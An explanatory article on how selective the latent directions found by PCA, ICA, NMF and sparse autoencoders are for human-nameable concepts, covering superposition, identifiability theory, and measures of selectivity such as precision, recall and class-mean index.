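# How selective unsupervised latent directions in neural networks are for concepts, and whether that matters for interpretability

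## Latent directions, concepts and what selectivity means

A neural network processes its input in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers called its activation vector. A language model computes one such vector at every layer for every token, which is a word or piece of a word. Interpretability is the study of what these numbers represent and how the network's output depends on them. A common technique is to have an algorithm find a new set of directions in the space of activations, without telling it what to look for, and then rewrite every activation vector in terms of those directions. Researchers hope that each direction will stand for one concept that a person can name, such as French text or the presence of a dog. Such a direction is called *selective* for that concept. In practice, many directions are only partly selective or not selective at all. It is unclear how much this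 matters, because several unselective directions can together carry all the information that one selective direction would.

### Vectors, directions and concepts

An activation vector with d entries is a point in a d-dimensional space. A direction is another vector in the same space, usually of length one. Multiplying the two entry by entry and summing the products gives a single number per input, the projection, which measures how far the activation lies along the direction. The seventh entry of the activation vector, for example, is its projection onto the direction with a one in seventh place and zeros elsewhere. Inspecting a network entry by entry therefore means choosing the network's own coordinates as the directions. The activation vector in those coordinates is the raw representation.

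In tests of a direction, a concept is a property of the input that someone can label independently of the network. A test of selectivity needs these labels, so it can only cover concepts that someone has labels for. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines a concept more broadly, as a distinct and reusable unit of information that need not have any natural human description. That may well be the better definition of what networks contain.

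The literature often uses the word "feature" for the direction, the concept and the number that the projection produces. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, call the units that their algorithm finds features. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, mostly mean the underlying properties that a layer stores. Barez and colleagues also require a feature to have a causal effect on behaviour. Using one word for all of these obscures whether the number that an algorithm returns tracks a property that a person has in mind. "Latent" is the safer name for that number, because it means only one coordinate of a decomposition, whatever that coordinate responds to.

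### Why leave the network's own coordinates

Some neurons track a single concept. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) give the example of curve detectors in the early layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier, but they found such neurons to be rare in large language models. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes them hard to describe and risky to edit.

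In some parts of a network, there is no reason to expect individual coordinates to mean something. Most current language models are transformers, in which every layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. No operation in the residual stream treats one axis differently from another. Elhage and colleagues show this for word embeddings by noting that applying any invertible linear map to the embeddings, and its inverse to the weights that follow, gives an identical model with entirely different coordinates. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks of a transformer, however, apply a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which encourages concepts to line up with the neuron axes. Elhage and colleagues call such axes a privileged basis, but warn that concepts may still not line up with them.

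The other reason is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions by representing them as overlapping directions. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at exact right angles to each other, but the number of directions at almost right angles grows exponentially with n. Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in small networks trained to represent five synthetic features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When all features were active most of the time, the network represented only the two most important, each on its own axis. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, it represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

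A reading along one direction also picks up any concept whose direction overlaps with it, which is called interference. Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, in which two independent concepts f₁ and f₂, each equal to 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, are stored in the single number h = f₁ − f₂. A nonlinear decoder reads f₁ as the positive part of h and f₂ as the positive part of −h. It fails only when both concepts are present, which happens with probability p². It therefore recovers a share 1 − p/(1 − p) of each concept's variance, or about 99% when each concept appears on one input in a hundred. A linear decoder recovers 50% however rare the concepts are. Overlap thus causes little error for rare concepts, provided that the decoder is nonlinear.

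Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues note that polysemantic neurons do not prove it, and cite work by Lecomte and others in which such neurons arise even though the concepts do not outnumber the neurons. Rotating the concept directions away from the neuron axes also produces polysemantic neurons. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition without referring to single neurons. Under their definition, concepts are in superposition when their directions overlap but some decoder can still recover them. No set of d directions can then give each concept its own, whereas concepts that merely sit at an angle to the axes can be realigned by another rotation, using only d new directions.

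### Four ways of finding directions without labels

With labels, the obvious method is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the concept from the activation vector. According to Barez and colleagues, supervised methods like this often beat unsupervised ones at detecting a concept known beforehand. But supervised methods can only find what someone thought to look for. A decomposition is a set of directions that an algorithm finds from activations alone, and it is attractive because it might include something nobody had listed. The algorithm uses a statistical criterion instead of labels, and the main methods differ in which criterion they use.

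Principal component analysis (PCA) subtracts the mean from the activations and finds the direction along which they vary most. Each later direction is the one with the most variance among those perpendicular to all the earlier ones, up to a maximum of d directions. Keeping the first few gives the best linear reconstruction possible with that number of directions. PCA uses no information about concepts, so it finds them only if the variance happens to follow them and they are perpendicular to one another.

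Independent component analysis (ICA) rescales the activations so that all directions have equal variance and no two are correlated, then searches for the rotation whose coordinates are as far from a bell curve (Gaussian) as possible. If the activations are linear mixtures of at most d independent, non-Gaussian sources, ICA recovers the sources. In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) expect non-Gaussian directions to correspond to concepts because a selective direction stays near zero on most tokens and responds strongly on a few, whereas a random direction mixes many influences and looks closer to Gaussian. Earlier work had found no advantage for ICA over newer methods, which Liu and Han attribute partly to the software. With the usual settings, the algorithm converged on 2 of the 12 layers of GPT-2 Small. After they normalised the activations and accepted fits in which a few components had not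 converged, it returned usable results for 10.

Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) approximates a table of activations as the product of two tables without negative entries, one containing the directions and the other giving the amount of each direction in each input. Latents can therefore only add to one another, never cancel, and the resulting parts are often easy to interpret. The result depends heavily on the number of latents, which the user chooses. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) points out that NMF with as many latents as dimensions just returns the neurons. When activations include negative values, as many do, researchers use semi-NMF, which keeps the amounts non-negative but allows negative entries in the directions.

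A sparse autoencoder (SAE) drops the limit of d directions. It is a network with one hidden layer, often many times wider than the activation vector, that learns to rebuild each activation x from a few active latents:

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ, with fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · x + cᵢ).

Here dᵢ is the direction latent i writes, wᵢ is the direction along which the encoder reads it, b and cᵢ are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty, λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)‖dᵢ‖, that pushes most latents to zero on any input. Newer designs replace the penalty with a hard limit on the number of active latents, or give each latent its own threshold. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million latents on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, then an Anthropic production model. On average, fewer than 300 latents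 were active per token, and together they explained at least 65% of the variance. About 65% of the latents in the largest SAE were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

An SAE also makes assumptions about the data, though they are less obvious than those of PCA or ICA. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) derives them from the form of the encoder. A latent with a ReLU or a threshold is active in a half-space, so it can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from the rest. An SAE with a fixed number of active latents suits concepts that differ in angle and all take up the same number of dimensions. In the paper's experiments, SAEs missed concepts that broke these conditions, and different SAE designs found different concepts in the same activations.

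### Two concepts in two neurons

A toy case shows that the choice of directions matters even without superposition. Suppose two independent concepts, A and B, are each present on half of all inputs, and a layer's raw representation consists of two MLP neurons. Neuron 1 equals 1 when A is present and 0 otherwise, and neuron 2 does the same for B. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives two new directions, the sum and the difference of the two neurons, each divided by √2 to keep its length at one. The four cases below are equally frequent.

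| A present | B present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Sum direction | Difference direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| yes | no | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| no | yes | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| yes | yes | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |

Neuron 1 predicts A with 100% accuracy. The sum direction determines A when its value is 0 or 1.41, which is half the time. When its value is 0.71, A is equally likely to be present or absent, so any guess is right half the time and the best possible overall accuracy is ½ + ½ × ½ = 75%. The difference direction has the same limit, because it leaves A equally uncertain when its value is 0. Together, the two directions predict A with 100% accuracy, because adding their values and dividing by √2 gives the value of neuron 1. The rotation therefore loses no information, but neither rotated direction is enough to determine A on its own.

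PCA cannot distinguish the two pairs of axes because the variance here is the same in every direction. ICA would recover the neuron axes, because a mixture of two independent quantities has a distribution closer to a bell curve than that of either quantity alone.

In this noiseless setting, the 75% figure holds at exactly 45 degrees, but any smaller tilt allows perfect accuracy. At 30 degrees, for example, the direction's value is 0 or 0.5 when A is absent and 0.87 or 1.37 when it is present, so a cut-off at 0.7 predicts A perfectly. Real activations are noisy, so accuracy would fall gradually as the gap between the two pairs of values narrows. Even at 30 degrees, B still shifts the direction's value by 0.5, so high accuracy from one latent does not make that latent selective.

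### Four separate questions

Discussions of whether a network "has" a concept in its latents tend to conflate several questions that can have different answers for the same layer.

In the toy case, the concept is decodable from the whole vector both before and after the rotation. Decodability also depends on the decoder. The two concepts that Shi and colleagues store in one number are almost fully readable to a nonlinear decoder but only half readable to a linear one. A concept can therefore be present even when a linear probe scores poorly.

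A concept is more concentrated when fewer latents are needed to predict it about as well as all of them do. Researchers measure this with k-sparse probes, which are linear classifiers that may use at most k latents. Concept A needs one neuron, or two of the directions at 45 degrees.

*Is a given latent selective for it?* A selective latent responds to only one concept. Neuron 1 meets this definition, but the sum direction responds equally to A and B. Templeton and colleagues test a closely related property that they call specificity, which is whether the concept is reliably present when the latent is active. For the latent they label "Golden Gate Bridge", they use another language model to judge whether the text that activates it is about the bridge.

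*Is the latent sensitive to it?* Sensitivity is how often the latent responds when the concept is present. The sum direction is above zero every time A is present, so it is perfectly sensitive to A, even though a third of its responses come from B alone. If the difference direction is passed through a ReLU, as in an SAE, the latent responds only when A is present without B. It then has no false positives for A but misses half of A's occurrences. Someone who looked only at the inputs that activate it would probably name it "A", and would then be wrong to treat its inactivity as evidence that A is absent.

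These answers also depend on which concepts are listed. The sum direction is unselective for A and for B, but it tracks without error how many of the two are present. Elhage and colleagues give a similar example, remarking that "cat" and "car" seem to be features, while cat plus car and cat minus car seem to be mixtures. Most people would agree, but their agreement depends on which properties they find natural, and perhaps on which ones recur across networks, not on the geometry of a single layer.

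Whether the network uses a latent is a separate question. Shi and colleagues propose a six-level scale for claims about features. Decodability is near the bottom, recovering the direction itself is higher, and showing that intervening on the direction changes behaviour in the expected way is higher still. They caution that evidence at one level does not carry over to the next.

### Selectivity in the probing literature

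"Selectivity" also has an older meaning, which is easy to confuse with this one. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) defines it as a probe's accuracy on a real task minus its accuracy on a control task. The control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random label, the same wherever the word occurs, so a probe can only succeed by memorising. Hewitt and Liang wanted to check whether a probe with high accuracy had learned the task itself instead of reading it off the representation. For part-of-speech tagging from ELMo, a language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two were about equally accurate on the real task, but the second relied much more on its own capacity to memorise.

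Selectivity in this sense is a property of a probe that reads the whole vector, and it carries no information about individual latents. Rotating the activation space changes neither accuracy, nor the difference between them, because a linear probe can rotate its weights to match. In the toy case, the measure would be the same for the neurons as for the sum and difference directions.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticized how the control task is constructed. A word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same label, which the paper argued makes the task trivial and quite unlike language. Researchers still use selectivity, with controls adapted to the problem. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies it to probes that predict which hidden states from a written-out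 chain of reasoning will succeed when patched in. One of its controls shuffles the labels among states at the same position in the chain, so that a probe can't gain selectivity just by detecting the position.

### Interpretive gain

Selective latents are neither necessary nor sufficient for a decomposition to be worth having. Its worth depends on its interpretive gain, which is whatever it lets people explain, predict or change about a network that they could not by studying the raw representation with equal effort. A striking latent shows that the structure is there to find, but the same structure may have been just as visible without the decomposition. *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (2025) therefore analyses unmodified hidden activations first, as a baseline for distinguishing what training put there from what an auxiliary model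 imposes. Liu and Han ask how much structure a lightweight method like ICA can expose without training an SAE.

"Equal effort" has to cover the labelled examples, the time spent describing latents and the number of candidates. A large SAE offers millions of candidates for the best match to a concept, while the raw coordinates offer perhaps a few thousand, so the SAE would have some advantage even if its extra directions were arbitrary.

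A decomposition that only changes coordinates, such as PCA or ICA with all d components kept, cannot improve a linear probe on the whole vector, because any linear readout of the new coordinates is also a linear readout of the old ones. Any gain has to come when people look at a few latents at a time, describe them or intervene on them. Suppose that the network's own coordinates were the sum and difference directions. Recovering the hidden axes would then raise the best single-latent prediction of A from 75% to 100%, while a probe on both coordinates would stay at 100%. If the next layer's output depended only on how many of the two concepts were present, the sum direction would explain that layer better than the two selective axes, even though it is not selective for either concept.

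## What theory says about finding concepts without labels

A linear change of coordinates makes a concept easier to find only if one of the new directions lies close to the concept's direction. Theorems guarantee that PCA, ICA and sparse coding recover the concept directions when the concepts meet certain conditions, such as statistical independence, but the concepts in a trained network may not meet them.

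### What new coordinates can change

Let x be a layer's raw representation (the argument is the same for the residual stream, MLP outputs and MLP neurons), and let z = Ax be the same activation after an invertible linear decomposition. A linear probe on x computes w · x, plus a constant. Because x = A⁻¹z,

w · x = (A⁻ᵀw) · z,

where A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse of A. A probe on z with the weights A⁻ᵀw therefore gives the same score on every input. The argument also works in reverse, so the best possible accuracy is the same in both coordinate systems. If PCA or ICA keeps fewer than d components, the best accuracy can only stay the same or fall.

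The proof assumes an unregularised probe. Researchers usually train probes with a penalty on large weights, and this penalty can depend on the coordinates. A penalty on the sum of squared weights does not change under rotation, but ICA first rescales all directions to equal variance, which reduces the penalty for using directions that originally varied little. A penalty on the sum of absolute weights changes even under rotation. For example, a probe with weights (1, 0) has a penalty of 1, but if the axes are rotated by 45 degrees, the same probe has two weights of size 0.71 and a penalty of 1.41. A small gap in accuracy between two regularised probes may therefore come from the penalty.

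A linear decomposition can also change the number of non-zero weights, which is how it can help. The vector w may have d non-zero entries while A⁻ᵀw has only one, or the other way round, as in the 45-degree example.

The latents of an SAE are functions of x too, so they cannot contain information that x lacks, and an SAE with imperfect reconstruction may lose some. However, the ReLU can help separate inputs that a linear probe cannot. Suppose someone wants to use the two neurons that record concepts A and B to detect inputs with exactly one of the concepts. No linear probe on the neurons can do this, because no straight line separates (1, 0) and (0, 1) from (0, 0) and (1, 1). But if the difference direction and its opposite each pass through a ReLU, one latent equals 0.71 when only A is present, and the other equals 0.71 when only B is present. Their sum is above zero only when exactly one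 concept is present.

A linear probe on these latents is a nonlinear classifier of x. If it beats a linear probe on the raw activations, a small nonlinear probe on those activations might do just as well, so a fair comparison should include one.

### When PCA and ICA must succeed

Asking whether a method finds the true directions assumes that they exist. Let s be the list of concept values for an input, and suppose that the activation is x = Ds, where each column of D is one concept's direction. A method identifies the concepts if every solution that meets its criterion returns s, apart from a few trivial changes. Forré (2026) lists these changes in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*. Reordering the concepts, shifting one by a constant, or doubling its direction while halving its values does not change the activations, so the scale and sign of a latent mean nothing by themselves.

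*When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (Leemann, Kirchhof et al., 2023) restates the classical conditions for the internal representations of trained networks. PCA identifies the concepts if they are uncorrelated, have unequal variances and lie along perpendicular directions. The covariance matrix of the activations is then DΛDᵀ, where the columns of D are the concept directions and Λ is a diagonal matrix of their variances, so the concept directions are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix. If the variances are equal, PCA can't distinguish the concept directions from other pairs of perpendicular axes, as with the two neurons for A and B. Leemann and colleagues consider perpendicular concepts unlikely in practice.

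Graziani, O'Mahony and colleagues (2023) ran into this problem in *Uncovering Unique Concept Vectors through Latent Space Decomposition* when they applied singular value decomposition, a close relative of PCA that also returns perpendicular directions, to the image classifier Inception V3. One direction that mattered for the class "police van" responded to both vehicle parts and dog paws. They had to cluster the images that scored highest on it to get separate directions for the police logo and dog fur.

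ICA does not require perpendicular directions, but it does require the concepts to be independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated, and at most one of them can be Gaussian. After ICA equalises the variances and removes the correlations, it only has to find a rotation. If two independent concepts have values spread evenly between −1 and 1, the data fill a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees makes its coordinates dependent, because the second must be zero whenever the first is at its maximum. Only the original axes, up to order and sign, make the coordinates independent again.

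If two independent concepts are Gaussian with equal variance, no amount of data can reveal their original axes. Their joint density is proportional to exp(−(s₁² + s₂²)/2), which depends only on the distance from the origin, so rotating it changes nothing. If only one concept is Gaussian, this problem doesn't arise, because there is no second Gaussian concept to mix it with.

Forré also proves a version that allows Gaussian noise in the activations. It requires that no concept's values contain an independent Gaussian part and that D have full column rank, so there cannot be more concepts than dimensions.

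The assumption that each concept affects only a few coordinates can sometimes replace non-Gaussianity. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) points out that a rotation changes the number of non-zero entries in D even when it leaves the distribution of the sources unchanged. Under that assumption, a search for the D with the fewest non-zero entries may find the right rotation.

### More concepts than dimensions

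Under superposition, D has more columns than rows, so different lists of concept values s can produce the same activation. *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis* (2024) studies when the directions in D can still be recovered if the concept values are independent. Even when D is known, the activation does not determine s, so sparse coding chooses an s with few non-zero entries.

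Whether that choice is unique depends on the *spark* of D, the smallest number of its columns that are linearly dependent. If the spark is greater than 2m, no two different lists with at most m non-zero entries can give the same activation. If two did, D would map their difference to zero, and since the difference has at most 2m non-zero entries, 2m or fewer columns of D would be linearly dependent. Any d + 1 vectors in d dimensions are dependent, so the spark is at most d + 1, and uniqueness in this sense requires m to be at most d/2.

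Computing the spark is NP-hard (*Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency*, 2025), so researchers rely on conditions that are easier to work with. The usual one is low coherence, meaning that no two directions are nearly parallel or nearly opposite. If two directions are nearly parallel, moving weight from one to the other barely changes the activation, so a little noise can change which latent is active.

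Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, give an example with three concepts whose directions lie 120 degrees apart in a plane. The three directions add up to zero, so the true values (0.7, 0.5, 0.3) produce the same activation as (0.4, 0.2, 0), and a search for the sparsest values would reject the true ones. The SAE that Cui and colleagues analyse returns (0.3, 0, 0), which misses two of the three concepts. They also prove that the best SAE recovers every concept if concepts are so rare that almost every input contains at most one, and no two directions form an acute angle. The SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet had hundreds of active latents per token, so they are far from this case. However, the analysis leaves out the offsets and the sparsity penalty of a standard SAE, which might suppress some of the interference between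 concepts.

If D is unknown, the data must also be varied enough. Suppose D meets the spark condition and has m directions, with at most k active at once. *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (2011) proves that k × C(m, k)² suitably chosen inputs are then enough to determine D and all the codes up to order and scale, where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the m directions. For ten directions with two active at once, that is 4,050 inputs. For 4,096 directions with 40 active at once, a modest size for an SAE, it is more than any possible dataset could contain, though fewer inputs may well be enough. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (2016) extends the guarantee to noisy data and shows that some uniqueness remains when the conditions are only partly met.

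These theorems concern the best possible solution, which training an SAE may not find. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that one training algorithm recovers all the concepts if the data follow the paper's statistical model. But *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves that, for some sets of directions, two encoders can achieve the same reconstruction accuracy and still activate different latents on the same inputs, so finding the right directions is not enough to make the latents reliable.

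The sparsity penalty also favours some kinds of concept over others. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) derives conditions that any optimal solution must satisfy, whatever process generated the data. Sparse, independent concepts satisfy them whatever the angle between the concepts' directions. An optimal solution cannot include a latent that is active only when some other latent is also active, so it cannot have separate latents for "animal" and "dog".

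This happens because it reduces the penalty. Suppose that "animal" adds a vector u of length one and "dog" adds a further vector v of length one at right angles to it. With separate latents for u and v, every dog incurs a penalty of two. With a single latent pointing along u + v, the penalty is only 1.41, but the "animal" latent then doesn't respond to dogs, which is called feature absorption. A latent that fails to respond to some animals is therefore weak evidence that the network has no general concept of an animal. Dorrell also shows that, as the number of latents grows without limit, the optimum gives each distinct direction in the data its own latent, so the concepts found depend partly on how many latents the user chose.

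### Why no method can avoid assumptions

Before SAEs became popular, researchers tried to train networks to have selective latents, a project known as disentanglement. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that this is impossible in general without labels. For any two or more independent latents s with a joint density, there are infinitely many invertible functions f such that f(s) has exactly the same distribution as s, although every coordinate of f(s) depends on every coordinate of s. A process that generates data from s and one that generates it from f(s) can then produce identical data. An algorithm given only the data must give the same answer for both, so it is wrong about at least one.

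For Gaussian latents, f can be a rotation. For other distributions, f can stretch each axis until the distribution is Gaussian, rotate, and then undo the stretching. The theorem doesn't apply to ICA with non-Gaussian sources, because ICA allows only linear mixtures, which rules out this construction. Using ICA therefore requires assuming that the network represents concepts linearly.

Locatello and colleagues then tested how much this matters in practice. They used six methods to train more than 12,000 variational autoencoders on seven image datasets. These models compress an input into a few noisy latents and rebuild it from them. Random seeds and training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method. They found no way to pick out the well-disentangled models without labels, and no evidence that these models needed fewer labelled examples for later tasks. Their theorem covers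 arbitrary data, whereas real data may have structure that favours the right solution. An algorithm can only exploit that structure if its assumptions match it.

### Concepts that occur together

Independence is the least plausible condition for real concepts. Leemann and colleagues describe an image classifier that mistook a traffic light at night for a jack-o'-lantern, because most jack-o'-lantern photographs have dark backgrounds. A method that assumes independence is liable to mix "darkness" with "jack-o'-lantern", and then it could not show which one caused the mistake.

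They therefore looked for conditions that do not restrict how often concepts occur together. Under one condition, which they call disjoint mechanisms, changing one concept slightly affects different pixels from changing any other. Different parts of a bird, for example, occupy different parts of the picture. If the network also represents the concepts linearly and ignores image changes unrelated to them, the directions whose pixel gradients do not overlap are the concept directions, however correlated the concepts are.

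A weaker condition, independent mechanisms, allows two concepts to affect the same pixels if their effects are orthogonal. It needs the further assumption that the relative strength of the effects varies between images. Without it, the method could equally well divide the sky into left and right halves or upper and lower halves.

Leemann and colleagues tested both methods on two artificial datasets, and each method succeeded where its own condition held. They scored each method from 0 to 1 by how closely the directions it found matched the true concepts one to one. On images that satisfied the first condition but not the extra assumption, the disjoint method scored 1.00 and the independent method 0.24. On images of a single bar that varied in colour, width and position, the independent method scored 1.00 and the disjoint method 0.26.

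They also trained a classifier on pictures of simple shapes that vary in six known ways, and made the colours of the floor and the background increasingly correlated. The scores below are for directions in its six-dimensional internal representation.

| Directions | No correlation | Correlation | Stronger correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw axes | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| PCA | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
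| ICA | 0.65 | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| Independent mechanisms | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Disjoint mechanisms | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.44 |

ICA scored far higher than the other methods when its assumption held, but lost more than half its score when two of the six concepts became correlated. Its score rose again under stronger correlation, which Leemann and colleagues think happened because the two colours started to behave like one concept. The disjoint method was the most robust, but its scores were still far from 1. Its condition is also tailored to images, and it is unclear what the equivalent of separate pixels would be for a language model.

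### The geometry behind each SAE design

Hindupur and colleagues extend the lesson of Locatello's theorem to SAEs. They describe the encoder as a linear map followed by a projection onto a set of permitted codes. A ReLU SAE permits all codes without negative entries, and an SAE with a fixed number k of active latents further limits these to codes with at most k non-zero entries. The permitted set determines the shape of the region of activation space where each latent can be active, and a latent can be selective for a concept only if that region matches the one the concept occupies.

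A ReLU latent is active in a half-space, which makes it hard to isolate the nearer of two concepts that lie in the same direction from the origin. A half-space that includes the nearer concept usually includes the farther one too. Any half-space that excludes the farther one also contains the origin and every point beyond it on the same line. In a two-dimensional test with clusters of points as concepts, ReLU latents achieved a perfect F1 score, which accounts for both false positives and misses, on a cluster that a straight line could separate from the others, but never exceeded 0.5 on one that a line could not separate.

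Hindupur and colleagues tested SAEs with a fixed k on five synthetic clusters with 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. The SAEs explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the cluster's dimension, so a k that suits one concept will be too large or too small for one with a different dimension. They cite the days of the week, which language models appear to arrange in a circle, as a sign that some real concepts occupy more than one dimension.

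Hindupur and colleagues' own design, SpaDE, measures the distance from an activation to a set of learned reference points and lets the number of active latents vary. It scored perfectly on both two-dimensional clusters. But it also rests on an assumption, that distance separates the concepts, and it can split one concept into several pieces. They do not claim that it is the best design in general. Their experiments used mutually exclusive concepts, which are simpler than the overlapping ones in ordinary text.

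### How well real activations fit

Selectivity therefore depends on how well an algorithm matches its data. A low reconstruction error does not establish that match, so it has to be tested against labelled concepts. Agreement between training runs cannot replace this test, because PCA returns the same directions every time if the variances differ, whether or not those directions correspond to concepts. Disagreement between runs is more informative, since at most one of two conflicting sets of directions can be the true one.

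A method can still work well when its assumptions hold only approximately. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) acknowledges that a sparse decomposition need not be interpretable, but argues that SAE latents turned out to be remarkably interpretable compared with those of other unsupervised methods. Liu and Han found that the directions SAEs write in three language models are much further from Gaussian than random directions are. This is better evidence than the same finding for ICA, because ICA searches for non-Gaussian directions. But it supports only one of ICA's two conditions, non-Gaussianity, and not independence, because a direction can be strongly non-Gaussian while the concept it tracks is correlated with many others.

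Nelson and colleagues proved that two SAEs must find nearly the same directions and codes if both reconstruct the data well, their codes are varied enough, and latents that occur in the data overlap little. They report that trained SAEs approximately meet the overlap condition. When they trained a standard SAE several times on the language model Pythia-160M, the matched directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.81, but only about 40% of the latents active in either of two runs were active in both. Allowing negative latent values raised this agreement to 63%. Adding a penalty on overlap then brought the directions closer to the theoretical condition, but agreement fell from 63% to 53%. The same penalty raised agreement from 52% to 59% on the image model DINOv2, so a closer fit to the theory does not reliably make latents more stable.

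The fit also depends on the data used to measure it. Dorrell found that real SAEs satisfied his conditions on the dataset they were trained on, and violated them more as the test data differed more from that dataset. Barez and colleagues describe improving the fit by fine-tuning a language model around a fixed SAE, so that the model's activations become sparse combinations of directions with little overlap, while largely preserving its performance. Concepts found this way belong to the fine-tuned model, and the original may represent them differently.

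## How selectivity is scored

Researchers have no standard measure of selectivity, and different measures can rank the same two latents in opposite orders. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) lists about ten measures from earlier studies, including recall, precision, F1, accuracy and overlap with labelled image regions.

### One latent and one concept

Suppose 50 of 1,000 inputs show a concept. Latent A fires on 45 of these and on 95 of the other 950. Latent B fires on 10 of the 50 and on nothing else. For simplicity, both latents equal 1 when they fire and 0 otherwise.

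The class-mean index compares a latent's average activation on inputs with the concept, m₊, to its average on inputs without it, m₋:

(m₊ − m₋) / (m₊ + m₋).

For A, the averages are 0.9 and 0.1, so the index is 0.8. For B, m₋ is zero, so the index is 1.0. It would still be 1.0 if B fired on only one of the 50 inputs. The index also requires non-negative activations. A raw coordinate that averages 0.3 with the concept and −0.2 without it would get a meaningless score of 5.

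Precision is the share of a latent's firings that occur on inputs with the concept. Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of inputs with the concept on which the latent fires. F1 combines the two as 2PR/(P + R), which is low if either one is low. AUROC is the probability that a random input with the concept activates the latent more strongly than a random input without it, with ties counting as half. B has many ties because it does not fire on most inputs of either kind.

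Network Dissection, a 2017 method for image networks, scores units against concept labels on individual pixels. If M is the set of pixels where a unit is strongly active and L is the set that people labelled with the concept, the score is the intersection over union (IoU), |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|. For the concept "dog", a unit that is strongly active on exactly the dog's pixels scores 1, and one that is strongly active across the whole picture scores the fraction of the picture the dog covers. The same formula works for whole inputs, and it ranks units the same way as F1, because F1 = 2·IoU/(1 + IoU).

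| Score | Latent A | Latent B |
|---|---|---|
| Class-mean index | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Precision | 0.32 | 1.00 |
| Recall | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| F1 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| IoU | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| AUROC | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy | 0.90 | 0.96 |

Latent B is better for treating each firing as evidence of the concept because it is more selective, while A is better for catching most occurrences because it is more sensitive. Accuracy is not very useful here because a latent that never fired would score 0.95.

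Precision also depends on how common the concept is. On a balanced test set of 50 inputs with the concept and 50 without it, A would fire on 45 of the former and about 5 of the latter, for a precision of 0.90. With 9,500 inputs that lack the concept instead of 950, its precision would fall to 0.05. Its class-mean index, recall and AUROC would be the same in all three cases. A latent that looks precise on a balanced benchmark may therefore fire mostly on inputs without the concept in ordinary text.

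### Do these scores overstate selectivity?

Gale, Bowers and colleagues (2020) measured the selectivity of hidden units in AlexNet, an early image classifier with 1,000 classes, in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*. The unit with the highest class-mean index looked almost perfectly selective, with a score of 0.94, but its precision among the 100 images that activated it most was only 0.11.

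An index of 0.94 means that the unit's average activation was about 32 times higher on its preferred class than on other classes. But images from other classes outnumber that class by roughly a thousand to one, so they can fill most of the top 100 even if only a tiny share of them activate the unit strongly. Across AlexNet's units, the index had a correlation of 0.38 with precision and only 0.09 with recall at 95% precision.

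11% is still about a hundred times what chance would give, so the unit does carry information about its class, and later layers could combine it with other units. But naming the unit after that class would be wrong for 89 of its 100 strongest responses. A unit that is accurately named can also have a high index. For example, one of AlexNet's output units had an index of 0.99 and a precision of 1.0. The index alone can't distinguish the two cases, so it needs to come with precision, recall and the concept's frequency.

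### Separating several concepts

Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, score how well a single unit separates k concepts. They estimate the distribution pᵢ of the unit's activations on inputs with each concept, and average these distributions to get M. The score is

D = √( [H(M) − (1/k) Σᵢ H(pᵢ)] / log₂ k ),

where H is entropy in bits. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if none of them overlap. The quantity in square brackets is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. It equals the mutual information between the unit's activation and the concept, provided that all the concepts are equally common. The square root makes small values look larger: a unit with 12% of the information needed to identify the concept scores 0.35.

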